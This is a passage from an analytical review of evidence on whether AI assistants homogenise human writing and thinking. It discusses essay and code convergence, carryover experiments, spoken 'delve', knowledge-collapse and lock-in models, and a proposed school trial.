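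The effect on variety may also depend on what the assistant replaced. Kaggle contestants have always been able to start from someone else's published program. The share of programs that were open copies was rising before ChatGPT and began to fall afterwards, although the change in trend was not quite significant (p = 0.065). Some people may have switched from copying a popular program to asking an assistant, which would reduce variety less than switching from working alone. Applicants also had shared sources, such as books of successful essays, but they were supposed to write about their own lives.

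### Scientific papers

A study of more than 400,000 academic papers in the Web of Science database also found convergence in ideas. After ChatGPT's release, authors published more papers, and the papers became more similar in both content and style, according to *AI与人*, a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (刘, 2026). The report does not give the size of either increase.

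The rise in output could contribute to the similarity. A researcher who used to publish one long paper on frogs and now publishes three short ones adds three very similar pairs to the database, even if different researchers' work has not become more alike. Comparing only papers by different authors would show whether this effect matters.

An analysis in *Nature* of 41.3 million papers, as summarised by the University of Chicago, found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't. It also found that AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics studied. The analysis concerns AI as a scientific tool, including for analysing data, so the range may have narrowed because the tools suit some problems better than others, rather than because chatbots suggested particular framings.

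By contrast, papers written with language models cited more diverse work than other papers, according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026). This is some evidence against narrowing, though an author can cite unfamiliar work without adopting its assumptions.

*Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that vocabulary became more complex while sentence structure became simpler in 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024. It places the turning point in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Researchers who look for a break in November 2022 may therefore look too early, and could attribute to AI a change that began before many people were using it.

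### Other explanations for the trends

Anything else that changed between 2022 and 2024 could also produce a before-and-after difference. For the college essays, the most serious alternative explanation is the US Supreme Court's June 2023 decision against considering race in admissions. Colleges responded by changing their essay questions. Fortune (2023) reports that the new questions asked about applicants' experiences as individuals, whereas the previous year's had covered books, volunteering and summer activities. If more applicants wrote about identity and hardship, their essays could have become more alike even without AI.

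Moon and colleagues found the strongest changes among minority applicants, whom the ruling probably affected most. But some of these applicants also had more to gain from help with English, so AI could explain the pattern too. The controlled experiments show that AI alone can cause such changes, but not how much of the change in real essays came from AI and how much from the ruling.

The pandemic is a weaker alternative explanation. If many applicants in 2020 and 2021 wrote about it, their essays would have been more alike than usual, which would hide a later convergence rather than create one. But the pandemic may also have changed who applied, and because each year's applicants are different people, nobody can repeat Burtch's veteran analysis on them. An earlier version of the college study reports checks that ruled out existing trends and the pandemic as explanations. Those checks can't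 rule out the court's decision, which came later.

All three studies rely on assumptions about what would have happened without ChatGPT. Burtch's equation extends the earlier trend in a straight line. This is risky because Liu and Shu showed that a decline that levels off can look like an effect of AI. The wording of Kaggle programs is fairly safe from this problem, since it showed almost no trend before ChatGPT's release. But the use of the seed 42 and the variety of the computer-science abstracts were already changing in the direction that researchers later attributed to AI.

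Errors in detecting AI text could also make AI appear to reduce variety in style when it hasn't. Binoculars flags text that is predictable to a language model. If writers on a forum became more conventional for reasons unrelated to AI, the detector would flag more of their stories, and their style would probably vary less too. On standard tests, the detector flags fewer than 1% of human texts, but those tests don't include a community whose style is changing.

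Detectors also miss a lot of AI-written text. By mid-2026, Burtch's classifier identified AI-written comments in only about 17% of programs, while 92% of programs that set a random seed used 42. Contestants may delete or rewrite an assistant's comments, in which case the true share of programs written with AI help is much higher. Or they may have picked up the habit from one another's published code, including code that an assistant wrote.

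### Texts and the thinking behind them

Carryover is hard to study with finished texts because it can look the same as assisted output. A program looks the same whether the programmer typed 42 from memory, which might be carryover, or an assistant chose the number, which is assisted output. Similarly, an applicant who writes an essay about resilience may have taken the theme from a chatbot, from a friend who used one, or from losing a football match.

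Essays could also converge even if the applicants' repertoires had not, if each applicant thought of five good subjects and submitted the one the assistant rated highest. Conversely, applicants who all think of their lives as a series of obstacles to overcome might write essays that look varied, because the competition rewards unusual details and each applicant could describe a different obstacle.

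Much of the thinking people do with an assistant never becomes a text. Someone who asks about her lonely father, for example, might read the answer and then take him to the doctor or phone her brother about the last bus.

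## Does the convergence last when the assistant is gone?

Suppose the town's assistant breaks down for a week, and that week the council asks for letters about a new problem, teenagers with nowhere to go in the evening. If the assistant's regular users cover as many frames as everybody else, the assistant had been changing their letters but not their thinking. If their letters still cluster on a few frames, the users themselves may have changed.

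A few researchers have run a controlled version of this test. They randomly choose who gets an assistant, then take it away and have everyone work alone.

### Five days with ChatGPT

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (*When ChatGPT is gone*, 2024) followed 61 students at one university for about a month. Each day for a week, the students spent three minutes listing creative uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, then worked on a product problem, such as new functions for virtual-reality glasses. On days 2 to 6, 31 randomly chosen students had ChatGPT and the other 30 worked alone. Nobody had it on day 1 or day 7. On day 30, everyone listed uses for a sponge in a follow-up survey, again without ChatGPT.

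The students with ChatGPT did much better while they had it. On day 6, their lists of uses scored 39.8 for novelty on average, compared with 14.8 for students working alone. On day 7 the scores were 17.6 and 13.0, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. But the former ChatGPT users' ideas remained more alike. The table shows the average similarity between the embeddings of the uses they listed.

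| | Control group | ChatGPT group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, nobody has ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Days 2 to 6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Day 7, nobody has ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Day 30, nobody has ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

About a quarter of the gap remained the day after students stopped using ChatGPT, and nearly half remained a month later. It's odd for an after-effect to grow, but the two differences, 0.03 and 0.06, may not be comparable. They come from different objects, and the control group's similarity ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 depending on the day.

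Other results from the same experiment are weaker. On the product problems, the similarity of former ChatGPT users' ideas on day 7 was 0.62, against 0.60 for the control group. Liu and colleagues also plotted the ideas on a two-dimensional map and measured how much area each group covered. For the listed uses, the two groups covered the same area on day 7 (0.22) and differed only on day 30 (0.15 for former users, 0.23 for the control group).

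The evidence for a return to baseline is also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues report in the text that there were no significant differences in creativity once ChatGPT was gone, but one table shows a significant advantage in novelty for former users on day 30 (p = 0.038), and another shows almost no difference. They conclude that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run", but five days of brainstorming is weak support for such a broad claim. These figures come from the 2024 preprint, and a later version appeared in the journal *Technology in Society*.

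### Sixty-one people and thousands of pairs

The day-30 gap is reported as highly significant (p ≤ 0.001), but its significance depends on what counts as an observation. The students listed 351 ideas on day 7, about 175 per group, which makes some 15,000 pairs within each group. Those pairs come from only about 30 people. A student who lists very ordinary uses raises the similarity of every pair that includes one of her ideas, because her ideas resemble nearly everyone else's.

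A simple model shows how much this can matter. Compare people instead of ideas, so that 31 students form 465 pairs, and let v be the share of the variation between pairs that comes from some students being more typical than others. Treating the pairs as independent then understates the variance of the average by a factor of

1 + v(n − 2)

where n is the number of people. If v is 0.2 and n is 31, the factor is 6.8, and the true margin of error is √6.8 = 2.6 times as wide as it appears. A result that looked like p = 0.001 would really have a p of about 0.2.

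We don't know v for these students, so this doesn't show that the finding is due to chance. One could check by randomly reassigning whole students to the two groups thousands of times and counting how often a gap of 0.06 appears. Liu and colleagues don't describe doing this or accounting for overlapping pairs in any other way.

Students may also have used ChatGPT outside the lab. The first seven sessions took place there, but the sponge task was part of a survey a month later. Liu and colleagues say that nobody used ChatGPT for it, but not how they checked. Five days of practice could have made the ChatGPT group more likely to consult it, and a few students doing so would produce a gap that came from assisted answers. If the control group used ChatGPT in the intervening weeks, that would shrink the gap and hide some real carryover. The supervised test on day 7 is more trustworthy, and the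 gap there was smaller.

### Ideas or strategies

In Liu's experiment, students could ask ChatGPT for anything. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues separated two kinds of help in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024). They asked 460 people to list creative uses for three objects, with two minutes for each. One group had no help, a second saw seven uses suggested by GPT-4o, and a third saw seven strategies for finding uses, as a coach might offer. Everyone then played the computer game Snake for a minute and listed uses for a new object without AI.

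In that last round, people who had seen strategies gave less original answers than people who had never had help (p = 0.009). Each person's ideas were also more similar to one another (p = 0.017), but this measures variety within a person, not across people. Kumar and colleagues report that ideas from different people in this group were more alike too, but they support this only with a description and a chart, without a significance test.

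People who had seen ready-made uses showed no significant loss of originality or variety once the suggestions were gone. This is weak evidence that convergence fades, because their ideas had hardly converged while they had the suggestions. They submitted fewer ideas than the seven they were shown, and their ideas were rated less original than GPT-4o's, so many people were apparently ignoring the list. The seven uses were also drawn at random from a pool of 20, so people saw different ones.

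In a second experiment, 640 people looked for a word that goes with three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". When those who had received hints from GPT-4o later worked on their own, their success rate was about 11 percentage points lower than that of people who had worked alone throughout. Those who had received answers did not do significantly worse. Each puzzle has one solution, so the experiment measured ability rather than diversity, but people again did worse after coaching than after answers.

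Kumar and colleagues suggest that the coached groups may have been tired from the extra reading or may have come to depend on the help. Tiredness would wear off by the next morning, but on a test given a few minutes later it would look the same as a lasting change.

### The wider evidence

In their meta-analysis, de Rooij and Biskjaer looked separately at studies that gave people new tasks after they had used AI. The convergence seemed to carry over to the new tasks, but this analysis covers only a small subset of the 19 studies, and they told Dolan the evidence is "preliminary". The subset may well include the experiments above, so it shouldn't be counted as separate confirmation.

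Newer work hasn't added much on this point. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, November 2026) lists persistence after AI is withdrawn among the known effects, citing a single reference. The paper's own large experiment measures hypotheses and stories that people produced while they had access to AI.

There are longer and larger studies of whether pupils learn less when they use AI. PPC Land describes research in which exam results fell among pupils who used AI for homework. The loss was small in the first month, reached 22% in mathematics after six months and then held steady. It also describes a randomised trial of about 1,000 Turkish pupils in which a specially built assistant did harm within one 90-minute session. According to *PAUSE* (2026), an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with tutoring software found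 that, after ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on problems AI can solve and later did worse on supervised tests.

These results make it plausible that months of use change what people can do alone, but they don't show that people become more alike. A class that has forgotten how to solve an equation may give more varied answers than one that remembers, because there are many ways to get it wrong.

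The brain-activity study that Sourati and colleagues cite, by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), has the same limitation. It had 54 participants, and those who had written essays with ChatGPT remained less engaged when they later wrote without it, according to the summary in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). That finding comes from a final session with only 18 people, some of whom were switching the other way, from no AI to ChatGPT. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, also question the analysis of the brain recordings and find inconsistencies in the reported results. Even if the result is sound, lower engagement doesn't show that the writers' ideas became more alike.

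### Borrowed words in speech

Researchers can look for carryover outside the lab in speech, since people rarely consult a chatbot mid-sentence. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) tracks words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", in podcasts and in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. It compares how often speakers said "delve" with a synthetic control, an estimate of how often they would have said it if ChatGPT had never appeared. In the talks, use of "delve" rose above this estimate by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.010). "Comprehend", "boast" and "swift" also became more common after ChatGPT's release. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that such words are turning up in everyday conversation.

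Academics often read their talks from a script that ChatGPT may have partly written, so a speaker who says "delve" may just be reading its output aloud. Unscripted podcasts are better evidence. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) uses only conversational podcasts for this reason. The shows are popular American ones about technology and science, whose speakers have probably seen a lot of AI-written text. The paper looks for 34 words that had become much more common since 2022. Some never came up, which isn't surprising because few people say such formal words aloud.

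The rise of "delve" is good evidence that people can pick up habits from AI-written text and keep them when they talk. Some speakers may have learned the word from colleagues, so it could spread to people who never use a chatbot. But someone who says "let's delve into why the last bus goes at six" has adopted a new verb without changing how she frames the question.

A word can become fashionable without making speech more uniform. If 90% of speakers say "explore" and 10% say "delve", the effective number of verbs (in the Simpson form) is 1.2. If "delve" rises to 40%, it rises to 1.9. Speech would become less varied only if "delve" went on to largely replace the alternatives.

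Other words do carry a frame. Someone who starts to speak of "screening" lonely people, or of their "digital exclusion", has also adopted a view of what is wrong. Researchers could look for conceptual carryover by listing the words that belong to each frame and tracking whether speakers on a given subject concentrate on fewer frames over time. They would still need human coders, because a speaker can say "screening" to object to it.

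### Three kinds of carryover

The word "carryover" covers at least three different changes in a person. A woman who asked an assistant about her lonely father might remember its suggestion that he see a doctor. She might instead have learned a method from it, such as listing causes and comparing remedies, and apply this to the teenagers as well. Or she might have lost practice in finding alternatives, because for a year she has seldom needed to look for one. (The attitude changes after biased autocomplete are carryover too, but of a position and not a frame.)

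| What carries over | Where former users become alike | What their ideas move towards | What happens after they stop using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered suggestions | Subjects they discussed with the assistant | The assistant's answers | Fades as they forget |
| A learned method | New subjects too | Whatever the shared method tends to produce | Lasts as long as they use the method |
| Lost practice | Any subject that calls for a search | Whatever comes to mind first | Recovers with practice |

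People might stay alike after the assistant is gone because they remember its suggestions, have learned its method or have lost practice at thinking of their own ideas. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could randomly give people different suggestions and different methods, then set two tasks without the assistant, one on the old subject and one on a new one. If answers become more alike only among people who saw the same suggestions, and only on the old subject, people are remembering the suggestions. If answers on the new subject become more alike among people who learned the same method, but not among those who learned different methods, the method is responsible. Lost practice would make users' answers more alike whatever they had been shown, and each user would run out of ideas sooner when asked for another way to see the problem.

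The experiments so far weakly support learned methods as the explanation. If the sponge was new to Liu's students, they can't simply have been recalling ChatGPT's suggestions for it. They don't seem to have run out of ideas either. On day 7, former ChatGPT users' ideas fell into 5.7 categories on average and the control group's into 5.8, and on day 30 the former users were slightly ahead. In Kumar's experiment, people who had seen AI strategies listed about as many uses in the last round as people who had worked alone. The strategies had given them a method, and this was the group whose ideas became less varied. They also tended to repeat themselves from one object to the next (p = 0.052). But neither experiment was a fair test of whether people lose practice, because five days, or three rounds of two minutes, is hardly long enough for that to happen.

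If what people keep from an assistant is its methods, the effect on a population depends on the method. A resident who has learned from an assistant to ask how a bus driver or a priest would see the problem may think of frames that would never have occurred to her otherwise. But if the whole town learns to start with the bus driver, many of the letters about teenagers will focus on buses.

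## Could narrowing reinforce itself, and what would be lost?

Suppose the council puts the letters about teenagers on its website, and a developer includes them in the training text for next year's assistant. Many of the letters focus on buses, so the new assistant suggests buses more often than the old one did. Residents take up the suggestion, and their next letters are even more alike. In such a loop, each new model learns from writing that earlier models influenced.

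The web already contains a lot of AI-generated text that could reinforce narrowing. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of the pages web crawlers can reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was growing by about 8 percentage points a year. It was lowest (11.6%) on the few hundred sites most central to the web's network of links, and highest (27.5%) on the least connected, such as small-business sites and personal pages.

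AI text may also be less varied. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English-language websites published between 2022 and 2025. Sites with AI text were more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.070, compared with 0.053 for other sites. Subject matter could explain part of this gap, if people use AI more for product pages than for local history. In months with more AI text, the sampled sites were more alike in meaning but not significantly more alike in style. However, 83% of the Americans surveyed thought that individual styles were disappearing.

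Studies like these miss part of the loop. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them by hand. The list comes from the model, but no AI detector would flag the article. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) point out in *Technohybridism* that the loop can also run without retraining. If the council borrows the phrase "digital exclusion" from an assistant and prints it in a leaflet, residents who have never used AI will pick it up.

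### When the loop stops

In the earlier example, people used the medical frame in 60% of their own writing, but after preference tuning the assistant used it in 92% of its answers and the transport frame in the rest. Suppose the assistant writes a quarter of all new text, and the developer trains the next assistant on all the new text and tunes it in the same way. The medical frame's share of the training text rises to 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 92%, or 68%.

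What happens next depends on the people who write the other three-quarters. They might keep writing from their own experience, which would keep their medical share at 60%, or they might copy the mix of frames in whatever they last read.

| Round of training | Medical share if people write from experience | Medical share if people copy what they read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| 2 | 68.5% | 74.4% |
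| 5 | 68.5% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 68.5% | 96.2% |

The loop nearly stops after two rounds if there is an independent supply of human ideas. Otherwise, the transport frame disappears even though nobody has argued against it.

Research on model collapse, in which models deteriorate by learning from other models' output, points to a similar condition. Liapis and Panagopoulos describe work by Shumailov and colleagues, who found that rare material disappears when models train indiscriminately on AI text. They also describe work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found that developers can avoid collapse if AI text accumulates alongside human text instead of replacing it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude that several prominent collapse scenarios are readily avoidable. These findings are more reassuring about models than about their users, because a model can stay fluent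 and accurate while the people who consult it come to think with fewer concepts.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models a feedback loop driven by people's choices. It represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with familiar ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to draw a piece of knowledge from the whole curve (like reading a book), draw one that is easier to get from an AI (like reading a summary), or do nothing. The AI offers only ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which in an ordinary bell curve would leave out about 45% of them.

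In the model, public knowledge is a curve fitted to the 100 most recent draws. People earn more when their draw moves this curve closer to the true one, and they learn from past rounds which kind of draw earns more. The model therefore has a built-in reward for originality, much as reading a whole book becomes more valuable when everyone else reads summaries.

Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth with the Hellinger distance. For two sets of shares, p and q, it is

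H = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The distance between a 60/40 split and the tuned assistant's 92/8 split, for example, is 0.28. After nine generations in Peterson's model, public knowledge was 0.09 from the truth when AI knowledge cost as much as the full kind, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when it was half the price. At half price, then, it was more than four times as far from the truth. (Peterson gives this ratio as 3.2, which doesn't fit the distances.)

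These results depend on the assumption that, every ten rounds, a new generation takes existing public knowledge to be the full range of what there is to know and searches only within it. When Peterson removed this assumption, public knowledge lost some of its tails but did not keep getting narrower. As in the calculation above, the narrowing continues only if people stop drawing on anything outside the loop.

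The AI in the main version of the model is also very limited, reaching only 0.75 standard deviations from the average. When Peterson let it reach two, it did little harm. The 0.75 limit may be too strict for facts, since GPT-5 offered nearly as wide a range of factual claims as web search in Wright and colleagues' comparison. It could be about right for the frame an assistant offers by default, but nobody has measured this.

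*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* uses "knowledge collapse" for a different process. People who work something out for themselves also add a little to what their community knows, and an AI that gives them the answer removes that contribution. According to MIT's summary, shared knowledge can spiral downwards once it falls below a threshold. This would reduce the amount of knowledge more than its variety. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the result depends on how far people cut back their own effort, which is assumed in the model rather than measured.

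### The lock-in model

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model users and an assistant that learn from each other. Everyone tries to estimate the same quantity, such as the share of old people in a town who are lonely. Users keep making their own observations, which contain random errors, and tell the assistant what they believe and how sure they are. The assistant gives each report a weight of λ₁, combines the reports and announces the result. Each user then gives that result a weight of λ₂. Both the users and the assistant treat what they hear from each other as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they said themselves.

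Suppose each of 100 users starts with one unit of confidence. The assistant receives 100λ₁ units, and each user gets back 100λ₁λ₂. If both weights are 0.09, that is 0.81 units after one trip round the loop, 0.66 after two and 0.53 after three. The echo fades, and new observations gradually bring everyone to the right answer. If both weights are 0.11, the echo grows to 1.21, 1.46 and 1.77 units, and it goes on growing exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate. Users then become certain of a wrong answer. With N − 1 users and one assistant, this lock-in happens when

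(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

If the weights stayed the same as the group grew, a billion users would seem almost certain to meet the condition for lock-in. But Qiu and colleagues accept that people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight. If the assistant simply averages its users' beliefs, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), and lock-in requires λ₂ to be above 1, which means users would have to trust the assistant more than they trust themselves. Some people may do so on some subjects, but this condition is much harder to meet than the one with fixed weights.

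Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in text, with GPT-4.1 nano playing both 100 people and the authority they consulted. On all four topics, the group moved to one extreme. Real people might not behave this way. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks of AI agents revising stories lost diversity, while networks that included people balanced creativity and diversity better.

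### A test on real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analysing WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips of the branches. They then measured the diversity of the concepts in users' own messages. If the smallest branch containing two concepts has size b, and the whole tree has size T, the pair's diversity is log b / log T. A pair whose smallest shared branch has size 100 in a tree of size 10,000 scores 0.5, and an unrelated pair scores 1. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

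Diversity fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the rise may reflect people discovering more uses for the models. When the analysis included concepts of every kind, diversity fell in both groups.

In their second test, Qiu and colleagues looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version of a model. A new version may have learned from more recent human text, so if the loop exists, diversity should start to fall faster. On the main measure, it did at all three switches they could test, but at one of them most of the other measures showed no significant change. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users across the switches. Diversity fell on all six measures, but the fall was significant on only two and narrowly missed significance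 on the main measure (p = 0.07).

This only partly supports the hypothesis, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having seen newer text. If the new version were more reluctant to discuss religion, users might raise fewer religious topics, and diversity would fall without any feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops happened and call the evidence "early-stage". Their measure tracks the topics people bring up with a chatbot, not the frames they use.

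### What pushes the other way

Some people apparently resist an assistant's influence on their choice of words. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) studied the abstracts of about 1.3 million scientific papers. They found that "delve" and "intricate" became less common from about April 2024, soon after researchers had named them as signs of ChatGPT, while "significant", which had attracted less attention, kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta think the first two words had acquired a bad reputation. Newer models might also use them less, as *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) points out.

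People mostly avoid the signs of AI writing that they have learned to recognise. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants who edited AI drafts to match their own style removed 23% of the em dashes but seldom removed words associated with AI. Avoidance can even reduce variety. For Mezeklieva's (2026) thesis, *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, people took turns editing a news article to make it sound more human than the output of a simulated model, which adopted each editor's tricks. The editors kept finding new ways to sound human, but the vocabulary became less varied with every turn. None of these studies shows people avoiding an assistant's ideas.

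There is less evidence that rewards for originality help. In Peterson's model they hold back the collapse, more so when people learn faster what rare knowledge is worth. But the model assumes that people learn this, and real rewards may be harder to see. College applicants have strong reasons to stand out, yet their essays became more alike after ChatGPT's release.

Using different models should help too (*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, 2025), but competing models currently give similar answers. Personalisation could separate users from one another, but Qiu and colleagues warn that it may only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Each user would then encounter fewer unfamiliar ideas, even if users as a group stayed diverse.

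An assistant can also introduce people to traditions they would never otherwise meet. A resident could ask how a Carthusian monk or a Hakka grandmother would think about living alone, and get a better answer than the neighbours could give, but would first have to know that these perspectives are worth asking about. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026) considers whether AI built around Hakka, a Chinese language and culture, could bring it back into wider use. It offers a framework and predictions but no results. One of its predictions is that ordinary AI rewriting will remove dialect.

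Checking is a more general counterforce. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes Collins and colleagues' simulations of Rogers' paradox, in which copying others takes little effort but leaves a population no better off, because copiers gather no new information. Adding an AI that learned from the population's average did not solve this. Simulated people did better when they worked a problem out again after a copied answer failed.

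### What diverse groups can do

If narrowing did reinforce itself, whether this mattered would depend on what different frames are good for. Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that groups of diverse problem-solvers can outperform groups of abler but more similar ones, because people who think alike get stuck in the same place. For example, a doctor might produce a better plan for lonely residents than a bus driver would. But a second doctor may have nothing to add to it, while the driver can see that half the residents have no way to reach the clinic.

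Hong and Page supported this with a theorem and a computer simulation. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem proves very little. It assumes that whenever the group is stuck short of the best solution, some candidate in the pool can improve on it. A large enough random group will almost certainly include that person. The rival team of "best" problem-solvers, drawn from an enormous pool, is effectively made up of copies of the single best one, who sometimes gets stuck. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions and reveals little about real teams. Thompson also thought the simulation showed the value of randomness rather than diversity.

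This criticism doesn't undermine the example of the doctors and the driver, which illustrates a smaller claim. When one adviser is stuck, another copy of that adviser doesn't help, and a different adviser helps only if they know the missing step, so diversity alone isn't enough to improve the plan.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman gives a different reason to value variety. In his models, scientists test whichever theory looks better to them and learn from colleagues' results. If everybody sees every result immediately, a few early results that are misleading by chance can lead them all to drop the better theory, and then nobody collects the data that would show it is better. Simulated communities that shared results less widely took longer to agree but more often agreed on the better theory. Zollman's example is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Doctors largely abandoned it after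 a 1954 study failed to find the bacteria, and returned to it only in the 1980s.

Suppose ten towns are considering a new scheme for lonely residents. It helps 60% of people, while the old scheme helps 50%. If one town tries it on ten people, there is a 17% chance that it will help fewer than five of them. If the other towns hear of this result before starting their own trials and give up, the better scheme is lost. If all ten towns run the same trial before hearing any results, the chance that they all get a result this poor is less than one in ten million.

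But independence can also leave towns with a worse scheme. If the new scheme helps only 40% of people, each town still has a 37% chance of seeing it help at least five people out of ten, so three or four of the ten towns would probably keep it. Disagreement is useful only when it lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends. An assistant that gave every council the first town's result would make a fair test less likely.

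### Experiences without a name

People can also lose the concepts they need to describe their own lives. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this kind of disadvantage hermeneutical injustice when it arises because a group has had little part in forming a society's shared concepts. Her best-known example is sexual harassment. Before activists named it in the 1970s, many women could not fully make sense of it or complain about it effectively.

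Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, argues that language models make such gaps harder to notice. A model learns from what people have already put into words, so it has little to draw on where the words are missing. It also smooths over awkward moments in conversation. Ramsoomair uses José Medina's term "epistemic friction" for the tension between clashing perspectives, which can show people that their shared concepts don't fit. For example, an old woman might be content living alone while everyone around her treats solitude as a medical matter. She could say she is coping well with isolation, but that isn't what she means. A letter drafted in those terms would read smoothly, and nobody would ask her what was wrong with it.

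Ramsoomair makes a philosophical argument and offers no new data. The argument also has to allow for the opposite effect, because assistants could spread existing concepts to people whose neighbours have never heard of them. A woman who described harassment to an assistant today would probably learn that the experience has a name, and perhaps that there is a law against it. The argument is strongest for experiences that nobody has named yet.

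*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) adds that the loss would extend beyond minorities, because everyone can learn from unusual cases. A model's defaults can persist even when a text has already departed from them. Rios-Sialer had Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, write love stories about a nurse. When a story began with a "nurse and his partner", the model sometimes twisted the text to make the nurse a woman.

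### The case for convergence

Doctors who once blamed ulcers on stress, diet and acid now blame most of them on bacteria or painkillers. That change reduced conceptual diversity by any measure, but it helped doctors cure patients. When people agree on a better concept because they have seen it work, they have learned something, and keeping every old theory of disease for the sake of variety would leave people less healthy.

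Shared terms also make cooperation possible. The council can't count its lonely residents, compare its figures with another town's or tell whether a scheme has worked until people agree on what "lonely" means. People need some common vocabulary even to argue. *Narrowing the Horizon*, which warns that accessible knowledge could collapse, grants that similar output "is not an issue in and of itself".

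So a fall in diversity doesn't settle whether anything has gone wrong. The arguments on both sides suggest four questions to ask about it.

| Question | Useful convergence | Harmful convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Why did people change frames? | They compared several, and one explained more or worked better | It was the first or only frame they met |
| How independent were they? | People with different sources reached the same view | Everyone relied on one source, or on others who had repeated it |
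| Can they change back? | Some people still know the alternatives and test them | Hardly anyone can name an alternative |
| Does the frame fit the people it describes? | They can say what matters to them in its terms | They have to leave out what matters most |

The answers can differ within one town. If screening shows that many lonely residents have treatable depression, the town has a good reason to adopt the medical frame for them, but not for the woman who is content alone or the man who would go to choir practice if there were a bus home.

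## What study could show that sustained use narrows concepts?

The experiment by Liu and colleagues is probably the nearest anyone has come to testing whether AI use makes people more alike once the AI is gone, but it covered 61 students and five days of use. A stronger study would begin with a claim that could turn out to be false:

*After six months of ordinary use, people working without AI on a new problem spread over fewer frames than comparable people who had no assistant.*

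A study can refute the claim that sustained use narrows concepts only if researchers specify in advance how much narrowing would matter. Suppose two people without an assistant choose the same frame 20% of the time, as they would with five equally common frames. Researchers could decide that narrowing matters if two AI users choose the same frame at least 25% of the time, as they would with four. If the 95% confidence interval for the increase ran from −2 to 3 percentage points, it would exclude a five-point increase and the claim would fail. If it ran from −2 to 12, the study would be too small to tell. The five-point threshold is a judgement, and someone who cares most about rare frames might want a different one.

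### A year-long trial in schools

Suppose 84 schools each enter one class of 25 sixteen-year-olds, and a computer assigns the classes at random to four groups. Everyone in a class has to be in the same group, because if only half the class had an assistant, those students would pass its ideas on to the rest. The study could also be run in workplaces.

| Group | What pupils can use for six months | What the group is for |
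|---|---|---|
| No assistant | Books, websites and each other | The baseline |
| One shared assistant | The same assistant, with its ordinary settings | The claim itself |
| Several assistants | One of five assistants, which differ within each class | Whether narrowing depends on everyone sharing one AI |
| Shared human source | A guide written by people, with finished answers to common questions | Whether any shared source would do the same |

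For the several-assistants group, the researchers would have to check that their five assistants offer different frames, and perhaps instruct each one to start from a different perspective, because models from different companies tend to give similar answers. The human guide is also an imperfect match, because participants can't ask it follow-up questions.

Pupils should be free to ignore whatever they are given, and the main analysis should include every pupil in the group the computer assigned them to, whether or not they used the assistant. If researchers looked only at pupils who took a lot of advice, they would be comparing different kinds of people. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes such a difference in a customer service field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, where the lowest-performing fifth of agents followed 39% of the AI's suggestions and the highest-performing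 fifth followed 18%.

All pupils take a test in September, before the groups start, another in March, when the assistants and guides are withdrawn, and a third in June. Teachers collect phones and supervise. At each test, pupils write short letters about three problems they haven't discussed in class, such as a street that floods or a village school with too few children. Some problems may attract more varied answers than others, so each of the three problem sets goes first to a third of the classes in each group.

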